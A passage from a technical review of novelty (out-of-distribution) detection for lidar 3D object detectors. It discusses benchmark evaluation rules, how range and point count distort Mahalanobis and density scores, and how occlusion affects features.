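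The detector can also change the ranking, as a later test on the same benchmark indicates. In *ALOOD*, Kösel and colleagues applied their earlier novelty classifier to two versions of CenterPoint, using the same driving data and unknown categories. With the voxel version, the classifier had an FPR-95 of 37.0%, better than the softmax maximum. With the pillar version, its FPR-95 rose to 66.7%, and its AUROC fell to 84.2%, six points below the softmax maximum.

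The FPR-95 of the softmax maximum hardly changed between the two versions (44.6% and 46.0%). A score computed from hundreds of feature channels is probably more sensitive to the network's design than one computed from the logits. The classifier takes the same kind of vector as input as the flow does, although its output is not a density score.

The Mahalanobis distance also performs differently across image models. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compared a range of large vision models and found that the score's performance "depends strongly on the representation". Performance varied with the local intrinsic dimensionality of the known vectors (roughly the number of directions in which a vector differs from its neighbours) and with how quickly the variance within a class falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. Both properties can be computed for PointPillars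 and CenterPoint without any unknown objects, which would show how much the two detectors differ in them before anyone runs another benchmark.

More than one of these explanations could be true, and the published results cannot separate them because the three studies differ in detector, driving data, known classes and definition of an unknown object. A good first test would be to run the flow from the 2024 study on pasted objects in nuScenes. If it did well, the most likely cause of its earlier failure would be the definition of unknown objects, but if it still failed, the cause would be the features or the training.

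### Later tests without density scores

More recent benchmarks do not settle the question because they omit the density scores. In *ALOOD*, published in March 2026, Kösel and colleagues report results for both versions of CenterPoint on nuScenes. They compare their method with the detector's output scores and their own earlier classifier, but not with the flow or the Mahalanobis distance.

Soum-Fontez and colleagues moved to Argoverse 2 because they saw several problems with nuScenes. Only one in four of its validation scans contains an unknown object. Its single 32-beam lidar records few points per scan, so detectors usually combine several successive scans. Moving objects then leave trails of points. Argoverse 2 has denser scans, recorded with two 32-beam lidars.

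Eleven rare categories from the dataset, including dogs, wheelchairs, strollers and school buses, count as unknown, and 15 count as known. The validation set has 28,271 unknown objects, about six times as many as nuScenes. It would be much better for testing a density score, but the published comparison covers only output scores and trained classifiers. ODIN had the highest AUROC of the output scores, at 85.9%, compared with 76.6% for CenterPoint's confidence.

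The same study gives another reason for caution about pasted objects. Soum-Fontez and colleagues trained their classifier on computer models of chairs, lamps and similar objects inserted into the scans. Its AUROC on the real unknown objects was 70.6%, compared with 86.8% when it was trained on real examples of the unknown categories. They attribute the poor result to the models being synthetic, so this caution applies more to the CARLA objects in the 2022 study than to the objects copied from real scans.

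No one appears to have published a Mahalanobis result for lidar boxes on nuScenes or Argoverse 2, so the evidence for this score comes from KITTI and Waymo, with detectors trained on three classes. Suitable data for a further test already exist, although a 2025 review by Li and colleagues blames the field's slow development mainly on a shortage of varied real-world datasets. The code for the nuScenes benchmark is public, and the score could use the same vectors as the flow. Because fitting the score involves no random seed, the result would also help show whether the flow failed because of CenterPoint's features or because of how the flow was trained.

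## Which objects the reported figures count

A published AUROC covers only objects that the detector boxed with enough confidence and in roughly the right place. Soum-Fontez and colleagues varied these two requirements on Argoverse 2 without changing their novelty classifier. The AUROC ranged from 84.9% to 93.6% and was highest when only 7.6% of the unknown objects were included.

### How a box enters the results

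Before an evaluation program can judge a novelty score, it has to decide which labelled object the box belongs to. The program of Soum-Fontez and colleagues handles each scan as follows:

1. Keep only the boxes with a detector confidence above a cut-off.
2. Sort them from the highest confidence to the lowest.
3. For the first box, find the closest labelled object of any class that no earlier box has taken.
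4. If the two centres are closer than a set matching distance, pair them. The object's label then determines whether the box counts as known or unknown. Otherwise, ignore the box.
5. Continue with the next box until no boxes or no free objects remain.

The program then compares each paired box's novelty score with a threshold. A known object accepted as known is a true positive, and an unknown object accepted as known is a false positive. (The published pseudocode gives the second case for both, evidently a misprint.)

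The reported figures exclude labelled objects for which the detector produced no box, and boxes with no labelled object nearby. Kösel and colleagues show a signboard that CenterPoint had detected as a pedestrian. Their classifier correctly flagged it as unknown, but their benchmark does not label signboards, so the figures do not include this correct result.

The pairing can also count an object as detected when the detector missed it. Suppose a person stands one metre from a cart, and the detector puts a pedestrian box on the person and a less confident bicycle box 20 centimetres closer to the cart. The program pairs the pedestrian box with the person, so the nearest unpaired object to the bicycle box is the cart, 80 centimetres away. With a matching distance of 0.5 metres, the program ignores the bicycle box. With 2 metres, it counts the box as a detection of the cart.

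Even the order in which boxes are sorted affects the reported AUROC. Soum-Fontez and colleagues gained two points by sorting them by the detector's confidence instead of the novelty score.

### Stricter rules, better figures

These are four of the six settings they tried:

| Confidence cut-off | Matching distance | Unknown objects counted | Known objects counted | AUROC | FPR-95 | AUPR-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
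| 0.5 | 0.5 m | 7.6% | 39.0% | 93.6% | 32.6% | 24.8% |
| 0.5 | 2 m | 11.7% | 42.4% | 91.4% | 38.7% | 22.1% |
| 0.3 | 2 m | 26.2% | 50.6% | 88.6% | 51.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.03 | 2 m | 38.9% | 55.4% | 84.9% | 62.8% | 17.5% |

All three measures get worse from the top row to the bottom. The first row covers about 2,100 of the 28,271 unknown objects, and the last covers about 11,000. The most likely explanation is that strict rules remove the difficult objects, both known and unknown, and leave those that are easy to tell apart. Wrong pairings probably add to the decline when the matching distance increases from 0.5 to 2 metres.

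AUPR-E fell even though the ratio of unknown to known objects is about 3.6 times as high in the last row as in the first, which on its own would raise AUPR-E. The ranking of the objects must therefore have become much worse.

The classifier finds the most unknown objects in the last row, which has the worst figures. At the FPR-95 threshold, it flags 67.4% of the counted unknown objects in the first row, which is just 5.1% of all labelled unknown objects. In the last row, it flags 37.2% of a much larger group, or 14.5% of all the labelled ones, but it also raises about 1.4 times as many false alarms on known objects as in the first row.

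Soum-Fontez and colleagues chose the third row as their standard setting. The paper reports two AUROC values for it, 88.6% and 86.8%, and the gap between them is almost as large as the gap between the results of the two sorting orders. The share of unknown objects counted also varies, from 26.2% to 24.1%.

The lower figure comes from a comparison with nuScenes. Under the same rules, only about 580 of the 4,513 unknown objects in nuScenes counted (12.9%). The shares of known objects that counted were much closer, at 50.2% on Argoverse 2 and 45.0% on nuScenes. The published nuScenes results use a stricter matching distance of 0.5 metres. Soum-Fontez and colleagues criticise that benchmark's paper for not reporting how many unknown objects its figures cover.

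The set of counted objects also depends on the detector. In *ALOOD*, Kösel and colleagues tested the voxel and pillar versions of CenterPoint on the same scenes. The ordinary confidence had nearly the same AUROC with both (85.1% and 85.2%), but its AUPR-E was 7.9% with the voxel version and 10.2% with the pillar version. This may be because unknown objects made up a larger share of the pillar version's counted boxes, or because the two versions rank the most suspicious objects differently.

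### Mostly carts and bins

These are the counts for the nine unknown categories in nuScenes:

| Category | Labelled objects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pushable-pullable | 3,332 | 73.8% |
| Debris | 620 | 13.7% |
| Bicycle rack | 274 | 6.1% |
| Stroller | 131 | 2.9% |
| Police vehicle | 73 | 1.6% |
| Animal | 37 | 0.8% |
| Ambulance | 30 | 0.7% |
| Personal mobility | 16 | 0.4% |
| Wheelchair | 0 | 0% |

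If the detector found every object, a score that flagged all the pushable-pullable items but no other unknown objects would have an FPR-95 of 26%. That would be better than the best published classifier's 37%, even though the score would miss every animal and stroller.

The results for animals would mean little in any case. The annotators labelled two scans per second (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025, *nuScenes Revisited*), and each scene lasts about 20 seconds, so one dog in view for most of a scene could account for all 37 animal boxes.

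Bicycle racks cause a different problem because the annotators did not label the bicycles in a rack individually, according to the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset. If a detector correctly finds one of these bicycles, the matching program may pair the detection with the rack and treat it as an unknown object. A low novelty score would then count as a mistake. The official detection metrics ignore bicycle racks, and a novelty benchmark could do the same.

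### How many alarms are correct

The earlier estimate of more than 10,000 false alarms on nuScenes used the printed total of 204,528 known objects, but the counts for the ten known classes add up to only 187,528. With this sum, and a detector that finds every object, the estimate falls to about 9,376 for any score. The number of correct alarms depends on the score's FPR-95:

| Score | FPR-95 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
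|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 36.96% | 2,845 | 9,376 | 23% |
| Softmax maximum | 44.60% | 2,500 | 9,376 | 21% |
| Normalizing flow | 85.88% | 637 | 9,376 | 6% |
| Random score | 95% | 226 | 9,376 | 2% |

With the printed total, the trained classifier's share would be 22% instead of 23%, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

The validation set has 6,019 labelled scans, so there are about 1.6 false alarms per scan. A car that braked at every alarm could not drive in a city. At a threshold that flags only 1% of known objects, a score would have to catch about 42% of the unknown ones for half of its alarms to be correct. FPR-95 doesn't show whether any of these scores can do that.

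Missed detections further lower the share of alarms that are correct. If the detector finds only 45.0% of the known objects and 12.9% of the unknown ones, as in the nuScenes comparison above, the trained classifier raises about 4,219 false alarms and 367 correct ones, so only 8% of its alarms are correct. This estimate is rough because the FPR-95 and the detection rates come from different evaluation rules.

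The choice of scans also changes the balance between known and unknown objects. On Argoverse 2, Soum-Fontez and colleagues used only scans with at least one unknown object, which raised the AUPR-E from 12.6% to 20.0%. Cars also drive through streets without unknown objects, so the lower figure is closer to performance on the road.

### Which unknown objects are missing

Distant objects with few lidar points are likely to drop out at every stage. Some never enter the dataset. Fong and colleagues explain that nuScenes discards boxes without any lidar or radar points because the objects are probably hidden or far away.

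The reported figures also leave out objects that the detector misses. Peri, Li and colleagues (2023) tested PointPillars on the labelled classes of Argoverse 2 in *An Empirical Analysis of Range for 3D Object Detection*. Its detection score, which combines precision with errors in position, size and heading, was 26.9 for objects within 50 metres and 13.1 for those between 50 and 100 metres. Detection probably worsens with distance at least as much for unknown objects, since the detector has never learned to find them.

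Whether a confidence cut-off mainly removes distant objects depends on the detector. PointPillars scored the same when Peri and colleagues extended the range from 100 to 150 metres. They conclude that PointPillars probably gives distant boxes lower confidence than nearby ones. CBGS, a similar detector that uses voxels, gave some distant boxes higher confidence than some nearby ones.

The 0.5-metre matching distance is another obstacle. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University consider it too strict for distant objects and propose a tolerance that grows with range. They noticed the problem with camera detectors, which estimate range less accurately than lidar, but a lidar detector also has to estimate an object's centre from the few points on its visible side.

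Large objects can fail the test even at close range. If a detector mistakes one end of a six-metre bicycle rack for a bicycle and puts a 1.8-metre box there, the centre of the box is 2.1 metres from the centre of the rack, which is too far to match at either distance. Strict matching can also exclude known objects, including many barriers that PointPillars has found. In the *nuScenes* supplement, its average precision for barriers rises from 9.1% with a matching distance of 0.5 metres to 57.4% with 4 metres.

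In tests of camera detectors, Montoya and colleagues found that unknown objects similar to the known classes were easier to locate but also easier to confuse with them. If lidar detectors behave the same way, the unknown objects that are counted are the ones that most resemble known objects, and strict rules should lower the AUROC. On Argoverse 2 they raised it, so the loss of sparse or badly placed objects may have outweighed this effect. Soum-Fontez and colleagues don't give the breakdown of missing objects by range or point count that would test this explanation.

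### What a study should report

The most important missing figure is unknown recall, the share of all labelled unknown objects that the detector finds. *Open-set object detection* (Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues, 2024) points out that FPR-95 does not measure unknown recall. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which scores individual points, already reports recall for whole objects alongside AUROC and FPR-95.

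Recall alone can be misleading, because a detector can raise it by drawing more boxes. *Knowing the Unknown* (2026), a study of camera detectors, therefore allows at most 100 boxes per image. A lidar study could either report the number of boxes or set a similar limit per scan.

Montoya and colleagues also propose dividing the number of unknown objects mistaken for known ones by the number of all labelled unknown objects. Combined with recall, this accounts for every unknown object. For Soum-Fontez's classifier on Argoverse 2, the FPR-95 threshold gives these results:

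| Cut-off and matching distance | No counted box | Accepted as known | Flagged as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 m | 92.4% | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| 0.3 and 2 m | 73.8% | 13.4% | 12.8% |
| 0.03 and 2 m | 61.1% | 24.4% | 14.5% |

Such a table shows that missed objects are the largest group in every setting. A low share in the second column is good only if the first column is also low.

Soum-Fontez and colleagues ask future studies to consider the detector's recall and state the confidence cut-off and matching distance. Studies should also state the sorting order and the choice of scans, since both changed Soum-Fontez and colleagues' results.

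Reporting results by range and point count would show where a score works. Waymo's *3d detection* benchmark already divides labelled objects at 35 and 50 metres and treats those with five or fewer points as a separate level of difficulty. A novelty benchmark could use the same groups and report how many known and unknown objects are labelled in each, and how many of them are counted in the results. If a group has only a few dozen unknown objects, as is the case for animals in nuScenes, its AUROC should include an error range calculated from individual objects, not from repeated boxes of the same object.

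## How range and point count shift the features

Fewer laser beams hit a car as it gets farther from the sensor. At 50 metres, its rear returns about a twenty-fourth as many points as at 10 metres. The detector's feature vector can change with the number of points, so an ordinary car may get a higher novelty score just because it is far away. The loss of points follows from the sensor's geometry, and part of the effect on the vector follows from the network's design. Published studies measure detection accuracy and uncertainty about box positions, but measure the features only indirectly.

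### Points on the rear of a car

A rotating lidar sends out beams at fixed angles. If neighbouring beams are $\Delta\phi$ apart horizontally and $\Delta\theta$ apart vertically, in radians, the gaps between them grow in proportion to the range $R$. A flat surface of width $w$ and height $h$ that faces the sensor therefore gets about

$$N \approx \frac{w\,h}{R^2\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\theta}$$

returns, so doubling the range leaves a quarter of the points.

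The car that recorded KITTI carried a Velodyne HDL-64E lidar 1.73 metres above the road, turning ten times a second, according to Geiger, Lenz and colleagues in *Vision meets Robotics*. They list a horizontal resolution of 0.09°, but Velodyne's *HDL-64E S2 and S2.1 User's Manual and Programming Guide* gives that value for five turns a second and 0.1728° for ten. The coarser value fits the data better, since it implies 133,333 laser points per turn and a KITTI scan contains about 120,000. The S2 version, which matches KITTI's specifications, spaces its beams vertically by a third of a degree down to 8.33° below the horizon and by half a degree below that.

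The rear of a car is roughly a rectangle 1.6 metres wide and 1.5 metres high. At 10 metres, it spans 9.15° horizontally, or about 53 scanner steps, and 24 beams hit it, giving about 1,270 returns. At 50 metres, it spans 1.83°, or 10.6 steps, and only five beams hit it, giving about 53 returns.

The nuScenes lidar is much sparser. AutonomouStuff's *HDL-32E* (2019), a data sheet for that sensor, lists a vertical resolution of 1.33° and a horizontal one of 0.1° to 0.4°. The coarsest horizontal value should apply at the 20 turns a second used for nuScenes. With the same mounting height, the results are:

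| Sensor | Returns at 10 m | Returns at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| HDL-64E (KITTI) | 1,270 | 53 |
| HDL-32E (nuScenes), one scan | 146 | 6 |

Point counts from real scans decline similarly. *Range Adaptation for 3D Object Detection in LiDAR* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2019) shows three objects with 1,305 points at 8 metres, 606 at 13 metres and 167 at 26 metres. These counts fall with roughly the 1.7th power of range instead of the square. The exact exponent means little because the three objects differ, but the beam layout may explain part of the gap. At 8 metres, the more widely spaced lower beams cover the bottom half metre of an object, so nearby objects get fewer points than the formula predicts.

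Dark surfaces can lose points faster than the formula predicts. Velodyne's manual gives a range of 120 metres for cars and foliage (reflectivity about 0.80) but only 50 metres for pavement (about 0.10).

A car's point cloud changes shape as well as thinning out with distance, because its horizontal surfaces disappear. A bonnet one metre long and one metre above the road spans almost 0.4° vertically when its near edge is 10 metres from KITTI's sensor, so it usually gets a row of points. At 50 metres, it spans less than 0.02° and almost always falls between two beams.

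### More points raise the maximum

The car's rear covers ten of PointPillars' 0.16-metre pillars if it lines up with a row of them. At 10 metres, each pillar gets about 127 points, more than the limit of 100, so the network discards some at random. At 50 metres, each pillar gets about five points.

For every channel, the network keeps the largest value among the points in a pillar. If adding points doesn't change the inputs of the existing ones, it can only raise this maximum or leave it unchanged. If the values in one channel, before the ReLU, were independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected maximum would be 1.16 for five points and 2.51 for 100. Neighbouring points on a smooth surface have similar values, so the real increase is probably smaller.

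PointPillars follows this rule only approximately, because three of each point's nine inputs are its offsets from the mean position of the points in the pillar. Adding a point moves the mean and changes these inputs for every other point. For example, suppose a channel measures height above the mean, and a pillar has points at heights of 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The mean is 1.0 metres, so the channel's maximum is 0.5 metres. Adding a third point at 1.4 metres raises the mean to 1.13 metres and lowers the channel's maximum to 0.37 metres.

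Lang and colleagues pad a pillar's unused places with zeros, which can also shift the features. If these zeros pass through the linear layer and the maximum like real points, they set a minimum value for each channel. A pillar with 100 real points has no padding and therefore no such minimum, so adding the 100th point can lower a channel's value.

The pillar vector also depends directly on range, because each point's inputs include its raw x, y and z coordinates. The same arrangement of points can therefore produce different vectors at different locations. Training may make the network insensitive to location, but the design does not guarantee this.

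### When a few points are enough

There is also reason to expect stable features, because each channel keeps the value of a single point. At most 64 points therefore determine a pillar's 64 numbers, and the other points could disappear without changing them as long as the pillar's mean stays the same. PointNet calls the points that determine the output the critical set, and reports that a small critical set can be enough for a whole object.

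PointPillars applies only one linear layer before taking the maximum, so the largest value in each channel always comes from a point that is extreme in some combination of the nine inputs, such as the highest, lowest or brightest point. A scan with fewer points gives the same vector only if it still contains these extreme points.

At long range, a scan often misses some of the points in an object's critical set. On the rear of a car, KITTI's beams are about 6 centimetres apart vertically at 10 metres and 29 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so the highest return from the distant car can be almost 30 centimetres below its real top edge. In a pillar with only five points, most of them are probably critical, and losing one is likely to change the pillar's feature vector. Features are therefore much less robust to missing points for sparse objects than for dense ones.

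### Empty pillars and the length of the vector

In KITTI, the horizontal gap between returns reaches 0.16 metres, the width of a pillar, at 53 metres. Beyond that, some pillars along the rear of a car contain no points, and at 70 metres about one in four is empty. In a single nuScenes scan, the gap reaches this width at about 23 metres. Combining several scans fills some of the gaps.

A single empty pillar can set a channel's output to zero in the convolutions that follow. A 3×3 convolution computes a weighted sum over nine cells, and in the first convolution an empty cell adds nothing to that sum. For example, a channel might add up three neighbouring pillars along the car's rear, each with a value of 1, and then subtract a learned offset of 2.5. The result is 0.5 when all three pillars are occupied, but −0.5 when one is empty, and the ReLU sets that negative value to zero.

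Lower maxima and empty cells could both shorten the vectors of distant objects. But some weights are negative, so an empty cell can also activate a channel, and the final layers may compensate for much of the loss. The design alone does not determine whether the vectors become shorter or longer with distance, and none of the lidar studies examined here reports vector length by range.

Short feature vectors got low Mahalanobis scores in Müller and Hein's tests of image classifiers. If distant objects have short vectors, a distant unknown object could look familiar just because its vector is short.

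### How range enters the covariance

Even a modest shift in the features affects the Mahalanobis score, because the score compares objects at all ranges with the same mean and covariance. To see how, divide the known vectors of a class into range bands. Band $b$ contains a share $\pi_b$ of the vectors and has mean $\mu_b$ and covariance $C_b$. The offset of any vector from the overall mean $\mu$ has two parts:

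$$f-\mu = (f-\mu_b) + (\mu_b-\mu)$$

Multiply this offset by its own transpose and average over the band. The cross terms vanish because $f-\mu_b$ averages to zero, and adding up the bands gives

$$\Sigma = \sum_b \pi_b\,C_b \;+\; \sum_b \pi_b\,(\mu_b-\mu)(\mu_b-\mu)^\top$$

The first sum is the average covariance among objects at similar range. The second is the covariance between the band means, which is zero if range does not shift the mean. The same formula applies to bands of point count.

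An invented example with one channel shows the consequences. Near cars make up 90% of the training set and have a mean of 0. Far cars make up 10% and have a mean of 4. The standard deviation within each group is 1. The pooled mean is then 0.4, and the pooled variance is

$$1 + 0.9\times(0-0.4)^2 + 0.1\times(4-0.4)^2 = 2.44$$

which gives a standard deviation of 1.56. Now add a near unknown object with a value of 3:

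| Object | Value | Mahalanobis distance, all cars pooled | Negative log-density, perfect fit to both groups | Mahalanobis distance within its own range band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical near car | 0 | 0.26 | 1.02 | 0 |
| Typical far car | 4 | 2.30 | 3.22 | 0 |
| Near unknown object | 3 | 1.66 | 3.57 | 3 |

With the pooled covariance, an ordinary far car looks more novel than the unknown object. A threshold set to accept 95% of all cars would be about 2.31, and it would also accept the unknown object. It would flag 49% of the far cars but fewer than one in a thousand near cars, so almost 99% of the false alarms would come from far cars.

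A density model that fits both groups perfectly ranks the unknown object only slightly above the far car. The object's value of 3 is unusual for a near car but quite normal for a far one. A score that doesn't account for range cannot use this difference, however flexible its model, whereas corrections for range are designed to use it.

### Shifts in the mean and differences in spread

Real feature vectors have hundreds of channels, and there the shift in the mean may matter less than the example suggests. Let $p$ be the share of far cars and $\delta$ the gap between the two means, measured by the Mahalanobis distance within the groups. If both groups have the same covariance, the squared pooled distance of the far mean from the overall mean is

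$$\frac{(1-p)^2\,\delta^2}{1+p(1-p)\,\delta^2}$$

In the example, where $p=0.1$ and $\delta=4$, the expression equals 5.3, the square of 2.30. It stays below $(1-p)/p$ for any $\delta$, and this limit is 9 when a tenth of the cars are far away. If the features were Gaussian, the squared distances of known objects in PointPillars' 384 channels would average 384 with a standard deviation of 28, so an extra 9 would hardly stand out. If only 1% of the cars were far away, the limit would be 99, which is more than three standard deviations.

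The limit of 9 does not apply to differences in spread. Suppose 10% of the cars are far, and the far cars have the same mean as the near ones but twice the variance in every channel. The pooled variance is then 1.1 times that of the near cars, and the average squared distance is 349 for near cars and 698 for far cars.

A near unknown object can easily fall between these values. If it differs from the near mean by an extra three standard deviations in each of ten independent channels, its squared distance averages about 431. It would stand out by more than three standard deviations if compared only with near cars, but in the pooled score it still looks much more familiar than an ordinary far car.

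Even a perfectly fitted normalizing flow would give far cars high novelty scores, because their vectors are spread more thinly through the feature space. Doubling the variance in 384 channels lowers the typical log-density by 133, and the rarity of far cars lowers it by another 2. The flow scores of near cars would have a standard deviation of only about 14.

It seems plausible that distant objects have more varied features, since a car with five or ten points can look quite different depending on which parts the beams hit. But their features could also be less varied if the network produces much the same vector for every sparse object, so the variation has to be measured.

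### Sparse objects that look alike

At 50 metres, KITTI's lidar gets about 24 returns from a rectangle of 0.6 by 1.73 metres, roughly the size of a standing person. The nuScenes lidar gets two or three in a single scan. With so few returns, a person, a post and a narrow sign may produce practically the same points. If the points and the surroundings are the same, the feature vectors are too, and no score computed from them can tell the objects apart.

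This failure is the reverse of the false alarms on far cars, and both can happen at once. In the one-channel example, an unknown object might have a value of 10 near the sensor and 4.2 far away. At long range, its pooled score is 2.43, just above the threshold of 2.31, so it counts as correctly flagged. But its features are almost identical to those of a typical far car, and the same threshold flags about half of the far cars. The alarm therefore reflects the object's range and gives almost no information about its type.

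If the feature vectors of distant objects spread out, the method falsely flags many distant cars as unknown. If the vectors collapse towards a region scored as familiar, it misses unknown objects. The balance between these two failures probably depends on the detector and the threshold. An engineer can tell the two cases apart only by comparing known and unknown objects at the same range.

### Accuracy and features at long range

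The clearest measurements are of detection accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested SECOND, a voxel-based detector, on KITTI. Its average precision for cars of moderate difficulty was 85.2% within 40 metres and 5.5% between 60 and 70 metres, although the latter figure may be based on few cars.

Such a drop does not prove that the features shift, since a detector with unchanged features could also fail for lack of information. Wang and colleagues come closer to the question by trying to remove the difference between near and far features. They divided the scenes at 40 metres and used two methods during training:

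1. A second network, the discriminator, learned to tell from a patch of features whether it came from near or far. The detector learned at the same time to produce features that fooled the discriminator.
2. For each far object, they computed a weighted average of the features of near objects, with weights based on width, height and heading. The training then pulled the far object's features towards this average.

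The second method is meant to give more weight to similar objects, but the printed formula gives them less, evidently because a minus sign is missing.

Using the discriminator and the weighted average together raised SECOND's average precision from 5.5% to 7.0% between 60 and 70 metres, and from 77.1% to 78.3% over the full 70-metre range. Over the full range, the discriminator alone reached 78.0% and the weighted average alone reached 77.9%. The full-range figures are averages of five runs.

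The gain suggests that near and far features differed in a way that hurt detection. The evidence is indirect because the paper doesn't report how well the discriminator could separate near and far features or how much those features differed. Precision within 40 metres also rose, from 85.2% to 85.8%, so part of the gain may come from the extra training objectives improving detection generally.

A network can easily learn to recognise range from something other than the object. Wang and colleagues left out the area closest to the sensor because it contains unique patterns, such as the shadow of the recording car, to which the discriminator could quickly have overfitted. Lidar features may contain other clues of this kind, and a density model fitted to them would learn these clues together with the appearance of the objects.

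Peri and colleagues' near-far ensemble uses one detector for nearby objects and another for distant ones. It runs the near detector more often to avoid immediate collisions. The two networks' feature vectors are not comparable, so a novelty score for such a system would need separate statistics for each detector.

### Uncertainty at long range

Results from studies of uncertainty are more mixed. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer (2018) trained a vehicle detector to estimate two kinds of uncertainty about a box's position. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the observations, and the network predicted it as a variance for each coordinate of the box's corners. Epistemic uncertainty reflects what the model has not learned. Feng et al. measured it with Monte Carlo dropout, as the variation in the predicted boxes over 40 runs.

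On 2,010 KITTI frames, the correlation with range was 0.537 for aleatoric uncertainty and −0.029 for epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty was also higher for car corners that faced away from the sensor. Epistemic uncertainty was often high for false detections and for vans and trucks, which were rare in the training data.

This result is encouraging for novelty detection because it suggests that a measure can respond to unfamiliar objects without rising steadily with range. But it is limited evidence about feature-based scores, because the correlations concern box position, not class, and a correlation near zero rules out only a linear trend. The test also excluded vehicles with a predicted probability below 0.5, which probably included many distant ones.

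Being independent of range does not make a measure a good novelty score either. Huang and colleagues tested a related measure, disagreement between runs about an object's class, and found that it detected novel objects poorly.

In *Towards Better Performance and More Explainable Uncertainty for 3D Object Detection* (2020), the predicted variance of a box's corners fell with range up to 10 metres and then increased. The paper attributes the initial fall to objects close to the sensor being only partly in view. The variance also differed more between objects at long range. These results are for box corners, not feature vectors, but if features behave the same way, distant objects would have the wider spread that produces high scores in the calculation above.

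Even the annotators' boxes are less certain for objects with few lidar points. *Labels Are Not Perfect* (2020) estimates how precisely the points determine the position of a labelled box. The uncertainty decreased as the number of points in the box rose, and it was lowest near the corner facing the sensor. The centres of annotated boxes are therefore less reliable at long range, which matters for studies that read features at those centres.

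*HeAL3D* (2025), which selects driving data for annotation, increases the uncertainty of boxes that are far away or contain few points, so that training includes more of these difficult objects. A novelty score is meant to flag unknown objects, so the same adjustment would add false alarms on distant cars.

### No breakdown by range in two main studies

Neither Huang and colleagues (2022) nor Kösel and colleagues (2024) report their novelty scores by range or point count. Huang and colleagues separate their results by the source of the unknown objects, while Kösel and colleagues give one figure per method for the whole nuScenes validation set. In their review, Li and colleagues similarly conclude that most work in the field applies existing methods to outdoor point clouds and overlooks properties such as sparsity and occlusion.

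Range alone can produce a respectable AUROC when results are not broken down by range. If 10% of the known objects and 50% of the unknown ones are far away, a score that is high for every far object and low for every near one, with ties broken at random, has an AUROC of 70%. Within each range band, its AUROC is 50%, no better than chance. If the unknown objects were closer to the sensor than the known ones, its overall AUROC would fall below 50%.

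Huang and colleagues kept each pasted object at its original range and balanced the numbers of known and unknown objects, but they do not mention balancing the ranges of the two groups. Some of the differences between object sources could therefore come from range. For example, the Waymo vehicles may have been farther away on average than the objects mistaken for pedestrians.

Point count could also influence the trained classifier in the 2024 study. Kösel and colleagues made artificial unknown objects by rescaling known ones, but they excluded objects with fewer than five points from this step. If those objects remained in the training set as known examples, the set had no equally sparse unknown ones. The classifier could then have learned to treat a very low point count as a sign of a known object.

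An engineer can check for these effects without any unknown objects. Plotting the novelty scores of held-out cars against range and point count would show whether distant cars cause most of the false alarms. The engineer can also train a simple classifier to predict from the detector's unchanged feature vectors whether a car is near or far. If the classifier succeeds on cars that were not in its training data, the vectors contain range information that could affect a density score. Comparing the spread of the vectors in each range band would then show whether the effect is likely to be large.

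## Occlusion, partial views and changes of sensor

A parked van can hide most of a car that is only ten metres from the sensor. The visible strip still returns many lidar points, but the detector gets no measurements from the rest. Greater distance, by contrast, makes the points sparser over the whole car.

The two effects can give the same point count. With KITTI's lidar, the rear of a car 10 metres away returns about 1,270 points, spread over ten of PointPillars' pillars. If a van hides all but a strip 0.32 metres wide, 254 points remain, as many as a fully visible car returns at about 22 metres:

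| Car | Points | Occupied pillars | Points per pillar |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 10 m, one fifth of the rear visible | 254 | 2 | 127 |
| At 22 m, whole rear visible | 254 | 10 | 25 |

The near car has two ordinary pillar vectors and is missing the other eight, while the far car has all ten, each computed from fewer points. The later layers therefore receive quite different inputs for the two cars, even though point count alone cannot distinguish the cars.

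### Hidden, missing and cut off

Xu, Zhong and Neumann (2021), in *Behind the Curtain*, found three reasons why parts of objects are missing from KITTI scans. In external occlusion, another object blocks the laser. In self-occlusion, the near side of an object blocks its far side. In "signal miss", the beam hits the object, but the material or the angle keeps it from returning to the sensor.

Self-occlusion affects every object, so the training data include it. It can still split a class's features into clusters, because the visible side depends on an object's position as well as its heading. If two cars are driving in the same direction as the sensor, the sensor sees the rear of the one ahead and the front of the one behind.

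An object can also extend beyond the sensor's field of view. *LiDAR Distillation* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives KITTI's vertical field of view as 23.6° below the horizon to 3.2° above it. With the sensor 1.73 metres above the road, the top beam is 2.3 metres high at a range of 10 metres and 3.4 metres high at 30 metres. A scan of a truck 3.5 metres tall therefore misses the top third at 10 metres but is almost complete at 30. The lowest beam meets the road about 4 metres from the sensor, so the scan misses the lower part of anything closer. Unlike sparsity, which mainly affects distant objects, truncation can make near objects look unusual.

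A detector like PointPillars has no input that distinguishes hidden space from empty space. The network represents a pillar with zeros both when beams pass through it, which shows that their path is clear, and when it is behind a van and unmeasured. *Lidar-based Object Classification with Explicit Occlusion Modeling* (2019) traces each beam to find the hidden area and gives this area to a PointNet classifier as an extra input, which improved accuracy significantly.

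The gain was much smaller when Xu and colleagues added a map of hidden and signal-miss regions to a detector. Average precision for KITTI cars of moderate difficulty rose from 83.7% to 84.0%. They attribute this to the regions containing mostly background. A learned estimate of which regions contain part of an object raised average precision to 86.6%.

### The cost of occlusion in detection accuracy

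The same study measured how much missing parts affect PV-RCNN. Xu and colleagues filled in each car's missing surfaces with points from similar cars, then trained and tested the detector on the completed scans. They first repaired external occlusion, then added repairs for signal miss, and then for self-occlusion. On the original scans, precision fell as KITTI's occlusion level rose. The gaps between levels shrank with the first repairs and disappeared with the last, when precision exceeded 99% at every level.

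The 99% figure probably exaggerates the effect. Xu and colleagues used the annotated boxes to fill in the cars in both the training and test scans, and left the background unchanged. A detector could therefore learn that a shape with points on all sides is always a car. The drop in precision on the original scans is more reliable evidence, but it reflects how well the detector finds cars and doesn't show how their feature vectors change.

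### A car with one visible corner

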